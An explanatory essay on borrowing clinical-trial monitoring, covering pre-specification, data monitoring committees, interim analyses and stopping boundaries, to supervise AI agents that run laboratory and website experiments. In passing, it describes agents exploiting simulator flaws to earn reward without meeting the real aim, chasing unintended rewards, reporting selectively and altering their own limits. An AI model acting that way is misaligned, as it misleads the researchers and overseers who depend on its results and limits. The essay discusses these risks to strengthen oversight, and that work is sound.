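# Supervising AI agents that run experiments: lessons from clinical trial monitoring

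## How clinical trials are supervised, and what experimenting AI agents do

Clinical trial monitoring is the practice of reviewing a medical experiment while it is still running, so that someone can change it or stop it early. Since the 1960s it has grown into a system of written plans, scheduled reviews of the data and independent committees. Experimenting agents, which are much newer, are AI systems that design interventions (changes made to a real system or to people to see the effect), carry them out, read the results and choose the next ones with little human input. Some run laboratory robots, and others change the web pages that customers see.

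Supervising AI agents that run experiments requires deciding who should be able to stop an experiment, on what evidence, and how soon. Medicine has already had to answer these questions for its own experiments. How much of its answers applies to agents depends on how similar the two kinds of experiment are, so this section describes both.

### The agent's loop in three systems

An experimenting agent repeatedly chooses an intervention, carries it out, measures the effect and decides what to do next. The last step includes deciding whether to stop, so an unsupervised agent also decides when its experiment ends.

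Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, use the narrower term "AI scientist" for an agent that generates hypotheses, plans experiments and executes whole research workflows with minimal human supervision. They also explain why such an agent eventually has to intervene in the world outside the computer. Existing data show correlations but seldom causes. Simulations help, but they are often crude, and agents are good at exploiting their flaws to earn the reward without meeting the real aim.

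AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, runs the loop on DNA. Its builders published it in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the system, describes how six agents built on large language models divide the work after a user types a request in ordinary language. A planning agent drafts a procedure with help from two others, one that searches the literature and one that tracks reagent stocks. A fourth agent turns the procedure into code for the instruments. A fifth schedules and runs the code, checks the results and reports to the planner, which decides whether the results are good enough. If they are not, the sixth agent proposes a reason and the loop starts again.

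In one experiment, the user asked for a way to build DNA strands with enzymes, putting high yield first and speed second. The agents compared two washing buffers and kept the better one. They then added a surfactant, raised the concentration of a cobalt salt that helps the enzyme, and used more of the enzyme and the DNA building blocks. The yield per step rose from 93.0% to 98.0%. When the planner then shortened the reaction time, the yield fell to 97.8%, and the planner ended the experiment. Nobody had listed beforehand what the agents could vary, and no person made the decision to stop.

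AutoDNA's longest demonstration stored a short quotation in 78 strands of DNA and read it back. In the 2025 version, this took 162.9 hours, 25 instruments and 9,365 hardware steps, and Wu and colleagues report that people only refilled reagents. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) gives 11,382 hardware operations for the version in *Nature*.

People did more than those figures suggest. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that they built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, helped out after a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. In *Nature*'s news report on the study, which Turner cites, the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks objected, "You set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop." Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's builders, replied that the laboratory would need a safety plan with explicit steps for human authorization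 and the ability to monitor and pause experiments in progress. This reply implies that the ability to pause experiments has yet to be added. AutoDNA does test its instrument code in a simulation before running it, which can catch an attempt to take a measurement before the sample is in place but doesn't show whether a step should be run at all.

In October 2026, Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* introduced two linked projects that use AI agents in wet labs, which handle liquids and biological material. The first project searches for aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and bind to a chosen protein. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026), agents designed about 1,000 candidates per round, over three rounds of about ten days each. For one target, the muscle protein myoglobin, the share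 of new designs that bound fell from 10.2% in the first round to 3.7% in the second. An agent analyzed the raw counts and found that 97% of the strands that also stuck to the wrong targets shared one type of fold. The agents moved most of the next batch away from that fold, and the share that bound rose to 33.5%.

Human researchers did all the bench work in this project and matched the sequencing data to the designs. They also held the test conditions constant, although the agents recommended other buffers and washing steps. But in every round, they sent the agents' DNA orders to the supplier without reviewing or curating individual sequences. Rounds of ten days would have left time for such a review.

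In the second project, a robot does the bench work. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called VERID, which keeps a software copy of the laboratory's current state, including every plate, pipette tip and volume of liquid. An agent's instructions must first run against this copy, and only those that pass go to the robot. In one case the software rejected a plan to lower eight pipette tips, spanning at least 72.0 mm, into a trough 71.2 mm long. In supervised runs, a human operator also had to approve the checked script. When a series of dilutions came out wrong, the agent blamed poor mixing, but the operator saw from the video and the shape of the wells that the tips were working too close to the bottom.

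Delley and colleagues also ran agents without supervision. An agent had to work out the make-up of unknown dye mixtures using one plate, a limited supply of tips and a camera. Over four cycles, one agent's error score rose from 247 to 307, where zero is perfect. The agent never saw the scores, and no one could have used them to stop the run early, because a separate instrument measured the true answers only after the run. A later agent that was given the first one's notes reached 58. All of these tests used food colouring and water, and a bad result wasted only time.

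The third system is an agent that runs product experiments on a website on a schedule. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, has published a working design for it, with a demonstration from August 2026. A team sets a goal, such as a 10% increase in the rate at which visitors put a product in their shopping cart. Each time the agent runs, it starts a new experiment, builds on the last result or waits for an experiment that is still in progress. For a new experiment, it proposes a change to the site and creates a feature flag, a switch that turns new code on or off for chosen users without reinstalling the software. A coding tool writes the change behind the flag, and the change goes live after an automated review. A tenth of the site's traffic enters the experiment, and half of those visitors see the new version.

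If the new version performs better, the next phase is staged exposure, in which more users receive the change only after the results from a smaller group are in. LaunchDarkly, the company whose service controls the flag, raises the share of users from 20% to 30%, then 40%, and eventually to everyone. Meanwhile it monitors the rate of software errors as a guardrail, a measure that is a reason to stop if it worsens, whatever the experiment's goal. If the error rate rises significantly, the service automatically switches the flag back. Teams can't choose the error rate as their goal, so that the measure of safety stays independent of the measure of success.

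People set the goal, and they can correct the agent's assumptions before it writes any code. They also decide what its tools can access, which in the demonstration was one code repository, one branch and one application. After that, the agent asks for help only when a change has failed validation three times. The same AWS agent both proposes and validates the change.

The demonstration used simulated visitors, so its large gains in sales measures are not evidence about real shoppers. The engineers did test the switch by triggering a false rise in errors, and the site returned to its old version within seconds. It is less clear whether the switch would act on the right evidence. The published dashboard shows an error rate of 0.507% for the new version and 0.498% for the old, with about 500 visitors in each group. Chance alone would usually produce a much larger gap. Either the rollback relied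 on other figures or the trigger was far too sensitive.

### A drug trial from protocol to final analysis

In a drug trial, no single party holds all of these powers. The most useful official description of how they are divided is *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines.

In an imaginary trial, 5,000 patients receive either a new heart drug or a placebo. The sponsor, the company or other body that starts the trial and is responsible for it, writes the protocol. This document fixes who may enrol, what dose they get, which outcome counts (say, death or heart attack within three years) and when the interim analyses will take place. An interim analysis is an analysis of the results before the experiment is complete.

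An ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) then judges whether the risks to patients are as low as possible and reasonable for what patients and science may gain. It keeps this responsibility for as long as the trial runs. The sponsor also appoints a data monitoring committee (DMC) of outside clinicians and at least one biostatistician, who review the results as they accumulate and advise the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial. The DMC works under a charter that lists its meetings, the data it will see and the recommendations it may make. The FDA wants everyone to agree on the charter before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols.

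The investigators, the doctors who run the trial at each hospital, enrol and treat patients. Monitors working for the sponsor check that the hospitals follow the protocol. When a hospital reports a heart attack, a separate endpoint committee may decide whether the event meets the protocol's definition. Many trials also have a steering committee of investigators, other experts and usually the sponsor's staff, which tracks recruitment and dropouts. Almost none of these people are allowed to know how the patients on the drug are faring compared with those on placebo.

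| Body | What it sees while the trial runs |
|---|---|
| Sponsor | Totals for all patients together, with no comparison of the two groups |
| Investigators | Their own patients' records, usually without knowing who gets the drug |
| Ethics committee | Blinded data, plus any significant new information that the sponsor or investigators report |
| Steering committee | Recruitment, drop-out and overall event rates, never outcomes by group |
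| Site monitors | Individual records, without the treatment |
| Endpoint committee | Records of possible endpoint events, without the treatment |
| DMC | Safety and effectiveness results for each group |
| Adaptation committee, if there is one | The interim results by group that its task requires |

Someone has to compare the treatment groups, because many harms can't be recognized from a single case. In the FDA's examples, one case of agranulocytosis, a collapse in certain white blood cells, may be enough to suggest that the drug caused it, but one heart attack in an elderly patient may not, since some elderly patients will have heart attacks whatever they take. Only a difference in rates between the groups can show that the drug is causing heart attacks. The DMC is generally the only oversight body that sees unblinded data, which show which group received which treatment, for both safety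 and effectiveness. It needs both because a drug that causes some serious bleeding may still be worth testing further if it also prevents a larger number of deaths.

At each interim analysis, an independent statistician prepares the comparison and presents it to the DMC in a closed session. The DMC may recommend stopping the trial because the drug does not work, puts patients at unreasonable risk, or has already clearly worked, but it usually recommends continuing. The sponsor makes the final decision, and the ethics committee must be told of significant developments. If the trial runs to its end, the sponsor's statisticians learn which treatment each patient received and carry out the analysis specified in the protocol.

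Some trials have an adaptive design, in which the protocol allows certain planned changes, such as dropping a dose, when the results reach a given point. The sponsor may give the decision to the DMC or to a separate adaptation committee. Either way, the FDA limits the committee to applying a plan written in advance, so it may not look at how the groups are doing and then invent a new change. AutoDNA's planner and the AWS agent do roughly that after every round, when they read the comparison and invent the next intervention.

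DMCs go back to the 1960s. In 1967 a committee led by the biostatistician Bernard Greenberg advised the US National Heart Institute that large trials across many hospitals should have their progress reviewed by experts not involved in the trial, and that every such trial should have a way to end early. The Coronary Drug Project, a large trial of heart drugs then under way, soon set up a committee to monitor its data. Drug companies began using DMCs more widely in the 1990s, while statisticians developed better methods for planned interim analyses.

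US federal rules require a DMC only for certain emergency research in which not all patients can consent. The FDA strongly recommends one for any trial in which patients risk death or serious illness, but its guidance is not binding. It doubts that a DMC is worthwhile for a trial that will end before the committee can usefully meet, unless the sponsor builds in pauses or arranges a faster independent review. The FDA's 2024 guidance is a draft that will replace the 2006 version once finalized.

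### Why borrow from trials

The case for applying any of this to agents rests on two similarities between their experiments and clinical trials. The first is that both expose others to harm, and nobody can know beforehand how much. A sponsor would not need a trial if it knew what its drug would do, and an agent would not need to test a new checkout page on customers if it could predict the effect. Because a review at the start cannot determine how much harm an experiment will do, someone has to watch the results as they come in.

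The other similarity is that whoever runs the experiment has a stake in the result. A drug company could earn or lose a lot of money. A company that deploys a product-experiment agent wants more sales and gives the agent a sales target. This is a problem even if the agent has no interests of its own, because the same process that searches for a success also evaluates the evidence on whether it has found one.

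Automated experiments can go wrong even when nobody is at risk. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the A-Lab, an automated materials science laboratory in Berkeley. A 2023 paper in *Nature* reported that the lab had made dozens of new materials on its own within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. This scrutiny came after publication, whereas a DMC reviews data while a trial can still be stopped.

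The stakes in the present demonstrations are too low to justify a committee of experts for each experiment. AutoDNA's demonstrations handled nucleic acids in tubes, VERID's tests used dyed water, and the AWS demonstration had no real visitors. Even with real visitors, a badly placed button would do far less harm than a dangerous heart drug. The stakes could rise, since the AWS design is meant for real users and Delley and colleagues hope to move on to drug combinations and living cells. The FDA does not ask for a DMC in every clinical trial either. The main idea of trial monitoring is a division of powers, and it applies even without a committee. Whoever runs the experiment does not alone decide whether it continues, and the grounds for stopping are written down before the results arrive. The AWS design already contains a small version of this in its flag service, which monitors a measure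 that the team cannot choose as its goal and acts on a rule set in advance. This version is crude, because in the demonstration it looked for software errors and would have missed any harm that did not change the error rate.

A harder objection is that these arrangements work in medicine because trials are slow and expensive, and because the people who run and review them know roughly what they are looking for. The arrangements depend mostly on eight assumptions, each of which could fail for an agent.

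1. The sponsor can fix the plan in advance, down to the treatment, the outcome and the analysis.
2. Looks at the data are few, so that statisticians can allow for each of them.
3. The people in charge can state the conditions for stopping beforehand, and stopping is itself safe.
4. Competent outsiders exist who can understand the experiment and judge its results.
5. Review comes before most of the harm, because patients enrol and fall ill over months or years.
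6. Experiments are few and separate, so that each can have its own reviewers and one trial's interventions do not disturb another's results.
7. The experimenter follows the protocol, apart from mistakes and occasional misconduct that inspection can find.
8. The people exposed to the experiment are known, and they have agreed to take part.

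## Pre-specification: deciding in advance what will be done and what will count

Trial monitoring starts from a written plan. Without one, a committee wouldn't know what the trial was meant to do, so it couldn't judge whether the trial should continue or recognize an improvised change. An agent that runs experiments may not be able to have such a plan. In AutoDNA, the user supplied little more than a goal, and the agents worked out the rest as they went along.

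Pre-specification means deciding, before any results exist, what the experimenter will do, what they will measure and what result will count as success. It differs from registration, which makes the plan public, usually as a dated entry in an official database, and from approval, which is permission from someone with the authority to refuse. A researcher who seals a complete plan in an envelope has pre-specified the experiment without registering it or getting approval. An ethics committee can approve a trial whose analysis plan is still vague, and a registry entry can be so loose that almost any result would fit it.

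For the imaginary heart-drug trial of the previous section, with a second dose added, a full plan would cover the following.

| What the plan fixes | In the heart-drug trial | What leaving it open would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults who have already had a heart attack | Reporting only the subgroup that did well |
| Intervention | One of two daily doses, or a placebo | Treating whichever dose worked as the real treatment |
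| Primary outcome | Death or heart attack within three years | Switching to chest pain if only that improved |
| Analysis | Every patient counts in the group they were assigned to | Leaving out patients who stopped taking the drug |
| Stopping plan | Dates of the interim analyses and the grounds for stopping | Ending the trial on a lucky day |
| Permitted changes | Dropping the lower dose under a stated condition | Presenting an improvised change as planned |

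The main reason to name one primary outcome is that each additional outcome gives a useless drug another chance to appear to work. Suppose the drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any single outcome. If the investigators measure 12 unrelated outcomes and report the best one, the chance that at least one appears to show a benefit is 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or about 46%. Real outcomes are usually related, which lowers the figure, but it still exceeds the 5% that readers will assume.

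### Evidence from medical trials

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none had been registered before publication, and 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 later trials had been registered before publication, and only 2 found such a benefit. Twelve of the 25 reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their investigators had been free to make that measure the primary outcome, the later trials might have looked almost as successful as the earlier ones.

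This comparison can't prove that registration caused the drop. The registered trials all came later than the unregistered ones, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have caused it. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether later trials more often compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, and found almost no change. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new drug to add, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials it paid for.

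Another doubt comes from the paper's tables, which show that 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. These trials must have registered after work had begun. Registration may still have committed the investigators to an outcome before the results came in, but it cannot have shaped the original design.

A comparison that doesn't rely on dates suggests the same thing. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* reports favourable results in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%), compared with 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). This isn't proof either, because investigators who skip registration may also be less careful in other ways.

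Registration also does little if nobody compares the paper with the plan. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. In 58, the outcomes in the paper differed from those in the protocol or registry entry without an explanation. The papers left out some planned outcomes and added an average of 5.4 new ones per trial without saying so. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found major differences in 76 of 285 registered trials in gastroenterology and hepatology, and the most frequent discrepancy was a change in when the outcome was measured.

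Goldacre and colleagues objected only to undeclared changes. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change, and they declared two late additions to their own study. They sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, but the journals published only 23 of the letters, and two of the five journals published none. Checking a single trial took between one and seven hours.

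### Planning for changes of course

An obvious objection to holding an agent to a plan is that people use agents because agents can change course. If the user could list every experiment in advance, an ordinary script would do. Drug trials have a milder version of this problem, which sponsors can address with the adaptive designs mentioned earlier. The current international text on these designs is a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. *ICH E20 Draft Guideline on Adaptive Design for Clinical Trials* requires changes to a trial to be "prospectively planned".

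For example, the heart-drug protocol might state that the trial will drop the lower dose if it has prevented too few heart attacks among the first 1,000 patients after one year. The rule specifies in advance how the trial will respond to each result, so statisticians can simulate the trial thousands of times with a useless drug and count how often the whole procedure, including any changes, would declare success. They can then set the thresholds to keep this false positive rate low, which they couldn't do if changes were made on a hunch.

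E20 was still a draft at last report. ICH released it for comment in June 2025, and FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is labeled "Not for implementation". Caidya (2026), in *Global Regulatory Updates on Clinical Trials (June 2026)*, lists no new ICH guideline on clinical trials for that month. Under the draft, sponsors should justify choosing an adaptive design. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* that drug companies have complained this takes more effort than justifying a conventional design. In medicine, then, anyone who wants more freedom to change course has to argue for it, while the agents in the previous section had much of that freedom from the start.

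Some of the agents' decisions would fit easily into an adaptive design. For example, the AWS system's staged exposure and automatic rollback already follow rules written in advance. The agent's next idea is harder to plan for because it may be a change that nobody has listed.

One way around this is to treat the agent itself as the rule. If its developers freeze the model, instructions and tools before the experiment starts, they have a fixed procedure for turning results into next steps. They can then test it on simulated or old data, much as statisticians test an adaptive design. In Google's aptamer project, by contrast, Cutts and colleagues used one agent system in the first round and a different one in the next two, so the improvement over the three rounds may be partly due to the change of agent as well as to the laboratory results.

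However, freezing the agent is a weaker safeguard than a written rule. An ethics committee can read a rule for dropping a dose and object to it. Nobody can predict a language model's choices from its settings, and testing it on old data shows only how it behaves in similar situations.

### A laboratory agent inside an approved campaign

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works under something closer to a protocol. The agent chooses which chemical samples to measure on an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its parts by mass. For the main test, chemists prepared a plate of 28 small wells. Most contained the same starting material with one of six oxidants at one of four strengths, and the agent had to find the well that produced the most of a certain dye.

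Before such a campaign, the agent drafts limits that cover the objective, metric, instrument method, injection volume, number of injections and the wells it may use. A researcher reviews and approves them once, then separately switches on the agent's ability to act. From then on, the agent picks each measurement without asking. Software checks every request against the limits and the state of the equipment, so the agent can't command the instrument directly. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted almost eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analyzed 16 results.

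The choice of metric affected which oxidants looked successful. Some used up nearly all the starting material but produced little dye, so an agent free to count consumption of the starting material as success would have wrongly identified several of them as good oxidants. Potassium permanganate produced by far the most dye, and a separate analysis of the same measurements gave the same result.

The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. In one case, the agent tried to submit an injection before the researcher had enabled it to act. The other 11 involved duplicate requests, conflicts over the instrument or a full queue. The agent never requested a forbidden method or exceeded its budget, so the run provides little evidence of how well the limits would stop an agent that tried to break them.

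A person, on the other hand, changed the limits almost at once. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the budget from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number went straight into the campaign record without passing through the approval step. A trial sponsor would have to write a dated amendment and normally get the ethics committee's agreement. As it turned out, the campaign used exactly 20 injections, but the researcher's request meant that the agent no longer had to choose which wells to skip. (Agents that alter their own limits are a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

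The researcher also approved the campaign only after the agent had submitted 11 injections, which did not count toward the budget. The approved limits contained no rule for discarding data. The agent itself judged that two wells had failed and that a measurement from a third was of low quality, and that measurement was left out of the main comparison. Chemists confirmed the two failures. A trial statistician would still want the rule in writing beforehand, because the same kind of judgment could remove an inconvenient result.

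Liu and colleagues then tested the agent's choices by replaying stored measurements. A simulated instrument returned the existing file for each well the agent selected, under budgets from 1 to 28 injections. In every replay with a budget of at least eight, the agent identified the best well, which it typically measured at about the seventh injection. Choosing at random would take 14.5 injections on average to reach that well. In the single replay with a budget of 28, enough for every well, the agent worked through the plate and reached the best well at injection 21. If this holds up in further runs, a budget affects how the agent searches as well as serving as a safety limit.

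These replays come close to the simulations that statisticians run for adaptive designs, but they leave out the most important case, a plate with no winner. Every replay used the same plate, which had one clear winner, so the replays couldn't measure how often the agent would announce a winner when there wasn't one. Replays also repeat the noise in the original data. With 12 or more injections, the agent always reproduced the full ranking of the six oxidants, even though three of them were too close for the instrument to separate. Only a new plate could show whether the order of those three was real.

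The checks control which requests reach the instrument but do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous, so an approved campaign can still be unsafe. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a chemical safety agent to assess the hazards before a researcher approves the limits.

### Committing to a direction or to a measure

A plan can also hold an agent to a research question while leaving the individual experiments open. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tried this in Station, a simulated research community of six AI agents that run experiments on neural networks. A run lasts 300 ticks, and each agent acts once per tick. After a warm-up period, every agent proposes a research direction to a Supervisor, another AI agent that may not run experiments or publish papers. The proposal must explain why the direction matters and commit the agent to it for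 at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor approves most proposals and then refuses almost all requests to change direction early.

In one task, the agents had to work out whether a game-playing program makes internal plans. They recovered 75.8% of the findings in a human study they had not seen. When Du and Chung removed the Supervisor and a second mechanism, which made agents review their own progress every 50 ticks, the figure fell to 57.9% and the average project shortened from 67.0 ticks to 55.5. Because they removed both mechanisms at once, the Supervisor's own contribution is unknown.

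Station's Supervisor exists to make agents persist, since they tend to drift toward easier questions. When an agent reports a negative result, the Supervisor is instructed to keep it on the same topic and have it fix its bugs or try another implementation. The agent can then keep trying new versions until one works, which a trial protocol is supposed to prevent by fixing the outcome and analysis in advance. A protocol also sets out which results would end the trial, while the Supervisor accepts an early change of topic only if continuing is impossible. The worst outcome in Station is some wasted computing, but the same instructions would be reckless for an agent whose bad results meant injured patients.

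Google's myoglobin screen shows the value of committing to a measure instead. To test the agents' DNA strands, researchers attached myoglobin to tiny magnetic beads, added the strands, washed away whatever did not stick and counted what was left. Because a strand can stick to the bead instead of the protein, or to almost any protein, they also ran the strands against bare beads and other proteins. By the raw count, the share of strands that became at least twice as common rose from 6.5% to 12.4% in the second round. Correcting for the beads turned this apparent gain into the fall described in the previous section. Among the strands that bound in the comparison with other proteins, the share that bound only myoglobin dropped from 75.0% to 19.1%.

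Without the controls, the agents would probably have designed more of the same sticky strands. Cutts and colleagues found that a conventional machine-learning model trained on early, uncorrected results learned to favour these strands and then ranked later ones the wrong way round. An agent can change its designs freely and still learn something true, as long as the test for success includes the right controls and the agent can't drop them when they show that a promising result is wrong.

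Approving each design would not have replaced the controls. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) reports that Google stresses the need for researchers to review sequences, check plans and supervise the robots, although nobody reviewed individual sequences in this screen. A reviewer might have questioned why so many strands shared one type of fold, but could not have known without the controls how few of them bound only to myoglobin.

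### Selective reporting by agents

Human investigators can gain from switching outcomes because a positive result looks better when published. An agent with a target to reach may have a similar bias, and it can try many more analyses before it writes anything down. Du and Chung evidently expected such problems. Station's self-review prompts include one question about whether the agent has dismissed a whole class of methods because of one run, and, in another prompt, a warning that agents there have often chased unintended rewards.

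*Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) introduced an automated audit that checks AI-written papers for scores that can't be reproduced and methods that are misdescribed. This should catch false statements, but selective reporting can consist entirely of true ones. If an agent runs 20 analyses and reports only the one that worked, every number in its paper may be reproducible.

The aptamer agents show how reasonable a late choice of analysis can look. In the myoglobin data, the analyst agent corrected for strands sticking to the beads by fitting a line relating how well each strand stuck to the bare beads and to the protein. For thrombin, a blood-clotting protein that was the project's other main target, it used a simple cutoff instead, because the line sloped the wrong way and would have produced more false positives. That was good statistical reasoning, but an agent that is allowed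 to choose a new method after seeing each dataset could also find good reasons for whichever method gives the most hits.

For their published results, Cutts and colleagues therefore set aside the agents' calculations and applied one procedure to all three rounds. This prevented anyone from tailoring the analysis to a particular round. The researchers describe these analyses as post hoc, so the procedure was not pre-specified.

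People can be selective about agents' results, too. Besides the tasks based on human studies, Du and Chung gave Station two questions with no known answer. They searched the agents' findings by hand and reported those that were new or matched other recent work. They disclosed this and published the agents' full dialogues, but readers can't tell from the reported successes how many findings were worthless.

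A complete log is the best remedy, because it shows how many attempts lie behind each reported success. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, proposes that scientists choose the experiments while the AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. Agents' work is easier to log than human investigators' work. Liu and colleagues' system already stores every tool call, its inputs and its result in order, whereas Goldacre and colleagues had to piece together each trial's history from protocols, old registry entries and appendices. The agent should have no control over the log, or it could be selective about what goes into it as well.

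### Open-ended exploration

Pre-specification is hardest in exploratory experiments, because nobody can name the primary outcome of a search for unexpected effects. People can still decide beforehand how much the agent may spend, which materials and methods it may use, how many users or samples it may expose, and which guardrail measures will stop it. They can usually also specify the controls and how the agent must score its findings.

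They can't specify at this stage what claim the search will produce. The usual solution is to treat that claim as a guess and run a separate confirmatory test. Someone writes down one hypothesis, one outcome and one analysis, and then collects new data. This test can be as fully pre-specified as a drug trial.

*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) shows why pre-specification is worth the trouble. Jain and Vedam studied whether it helps to restart a software agent that has not finished its task after a certain number of steps. At first, restarting appeared to raise the success rate by 2.29 percentage points, but the whole gain came from one failed attempt at one task. When they tried restarts on new tasks, under a protocol frozen in advance, the gain did not reappear. They also state which analyses they planned and which they thought of later, so that readers can weigh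 them differently.

Other claims have held up when tested again. Station's agents, looking for ways to stop an image-reading model from describing things that aren't there, found that halving certain internal signals raised its score from 28 to 35 correct answers out of 40. Because the agents had searched so freely, a gain of seven answers could easily have been luck. Du and Chung then tried the change on a larger set of questions and on other models, and it still helped.

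A confirmatory test can be run during exploration. After the second aptamer round, the analyst agent concluded that high scores from a popular structure-prediction program picked out sticky strands instead of good ones. The next batch included strands grouped in advance by that score. None of the 25 in the top group bound to myoglobin, compared with about a third of the main designs. The myoglobin designs have been checked less thoroughly. A second operator repeated the third-round screen and got similar results, but the researchers made and tested individual strands only for thrombin, where six of the eight bound.

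A confirmatory test protects the people who rely on the result, but not anyone the agent harmed while it was still exploring. So if an agent changes a live service or handles dangerous materials, people need to set limits on its actions before the first intervention, even if they leave every hypothesis open.

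## Interim analyses and stopping boundaries: how to look early without being misled

Even with a complete plan, someone who checks an experiment's results while it runs, ready to stop it, gets another chance at each check to see an effect that isn't there. This could mislead the investigators in the heart-drug trial even if they fixed their hypothesis, outcome and analysis in advance. Statisticians can correct for this error, but their usual methods rely on the second assumption listed at the start, that the data are checked only a few times. An experimenting agent may check after every result, as AutoDNA's planner did.

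### Why repeated looks mislead

To compare the groups, a statistician calculates a z-value, the observed difference divided by its standard error (roughly, the size of difference that chance alone tends to produce). If the heart drug does nothing, z lands above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time, so investigators who use a conventional 5% test declare an effect when z passes one of those values.

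The 5% applies to a single test. If the investigators test after each fifth of the patients and stop as soon as z passes 1.96, their chance of a false positive is about 14%. Five independent tests would give 23%, and the chance is lower here only because each look reuses the data from earlier looks. With ten looks, it is about 19%. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe described this inflation in 1969, and the University of Washington's course slides, *Interim Monitoring*, give 8.3% for two looks and 24.8% for twenty. Someone who never stops looking is certain to get a false positive eventually.

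The z-value drifts up and down as results come in, and the error comes from stopping when it happens to be high. A useless drug that seems to work after 200 patients will often look useless again after 400, but investigators who stop at 200 won't see the apparent effect fade.

This mistake is easy to make in website experiments because results arrive by the minute. Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments*, describe an online shop where one visitor in twenty buys something. The shop needs 147,456 visitors for each version of the site to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% change in revenue. An agent that checks after the first few hundred would see almost nothing but noise. Miller, in *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, warns that if you use the current estimate to decide when to stop, "your reported significance levels are garbage."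 He suggests that teams consider hiding the estimate until the experiment is over.

Bayesian statistics doesn't by itself solve the problem of repeated looks. A team might decide to stop a trial once the calculated probability that the treatment is better passes 97.5%. In *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) simulated trials of a useless treatment with 20 looks each. The 97.5% rule produced a false finding of benefit in 13.5% of them, compared with 14.8% for an uncorrected conventional test. The intended rate was 2.5%, which is usual in drug trials and corresponds to the same z-value of 1.96. To bring the Bayesian rule down to that rate, they had to raise its threshold to about 99.8%.

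McPherson explained the danger of repeatedly analysing accumulating data to doctors in a two-page note in 1974, but investigators were slow to adopt corrections. According to Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, one reason was that trials in the 1970s seldom had usable interim data early enough for a timely look. An agent doesn't have this delay, so it can be misled by looking early.

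### Three stopping boundaries

A stopping boundary corrects for repeated looks by requiring stronger evidence at some or all of them. This table lists the z-values that results must reach under the best-known boundaries for five equally spaced looks. The last row contains the z-values from a simulated trial, discussed below.

| | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
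| No correction | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Pocock | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 4.56 | 3.23 | 2.63 | 2.28 | 2.04 |
| Haybittle–Peto | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.96 |
| Simulated trial | 3.13 | 3.58 | 4.30 | 5.13 | 5.09 |

Pocock's 1977 boundary is the same at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 boundary starts very high and falls with each look. Its threshold at look j out of K is c√(K/j), where c is the threshold at the last look. For five looks, c is 2.04, so the first threshold is 2.04 × √5, or 4.56. In effect, this boundary requires the same running total of differences between the groups at every look, and the first few patients very rarely reach that total by chance.

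The Haybittle–Peto boundary, the simplest, stays at a z-value of 3 until the last look and then drops to the ordinary 1.96. This leaves the false positive rate slightly above 5%, so a stricter version subtracts the error used at the interim looks from the error allowed at the final test. The sudden drop also means that a trial with a z-value of 2.9 at the fourth look would continue, and would count as a success if z fell to 2.0 at the last look, although the evidence had become weaker. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary comes down as steeply as it can without allowing this.

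The choice of boundary affects when a simulated trial published by Sokolova and Sokolov would stop. The treatment worked, with true response rates of 45% in the treated group and 30% in the control group. Sokolova and Sokolov looked at the data 20 times, but taking every fourth look gives a series of five. At the first of these, after 40 patients per group, z was 3.13, high enough to stop under Pocock's boundary or Haybittle and Peto's. Under O'Brien and Fleming's, the trial would continue to the second look, at 80 patients per group, and stop there because z was 3.58, above the threshold of 3.23.

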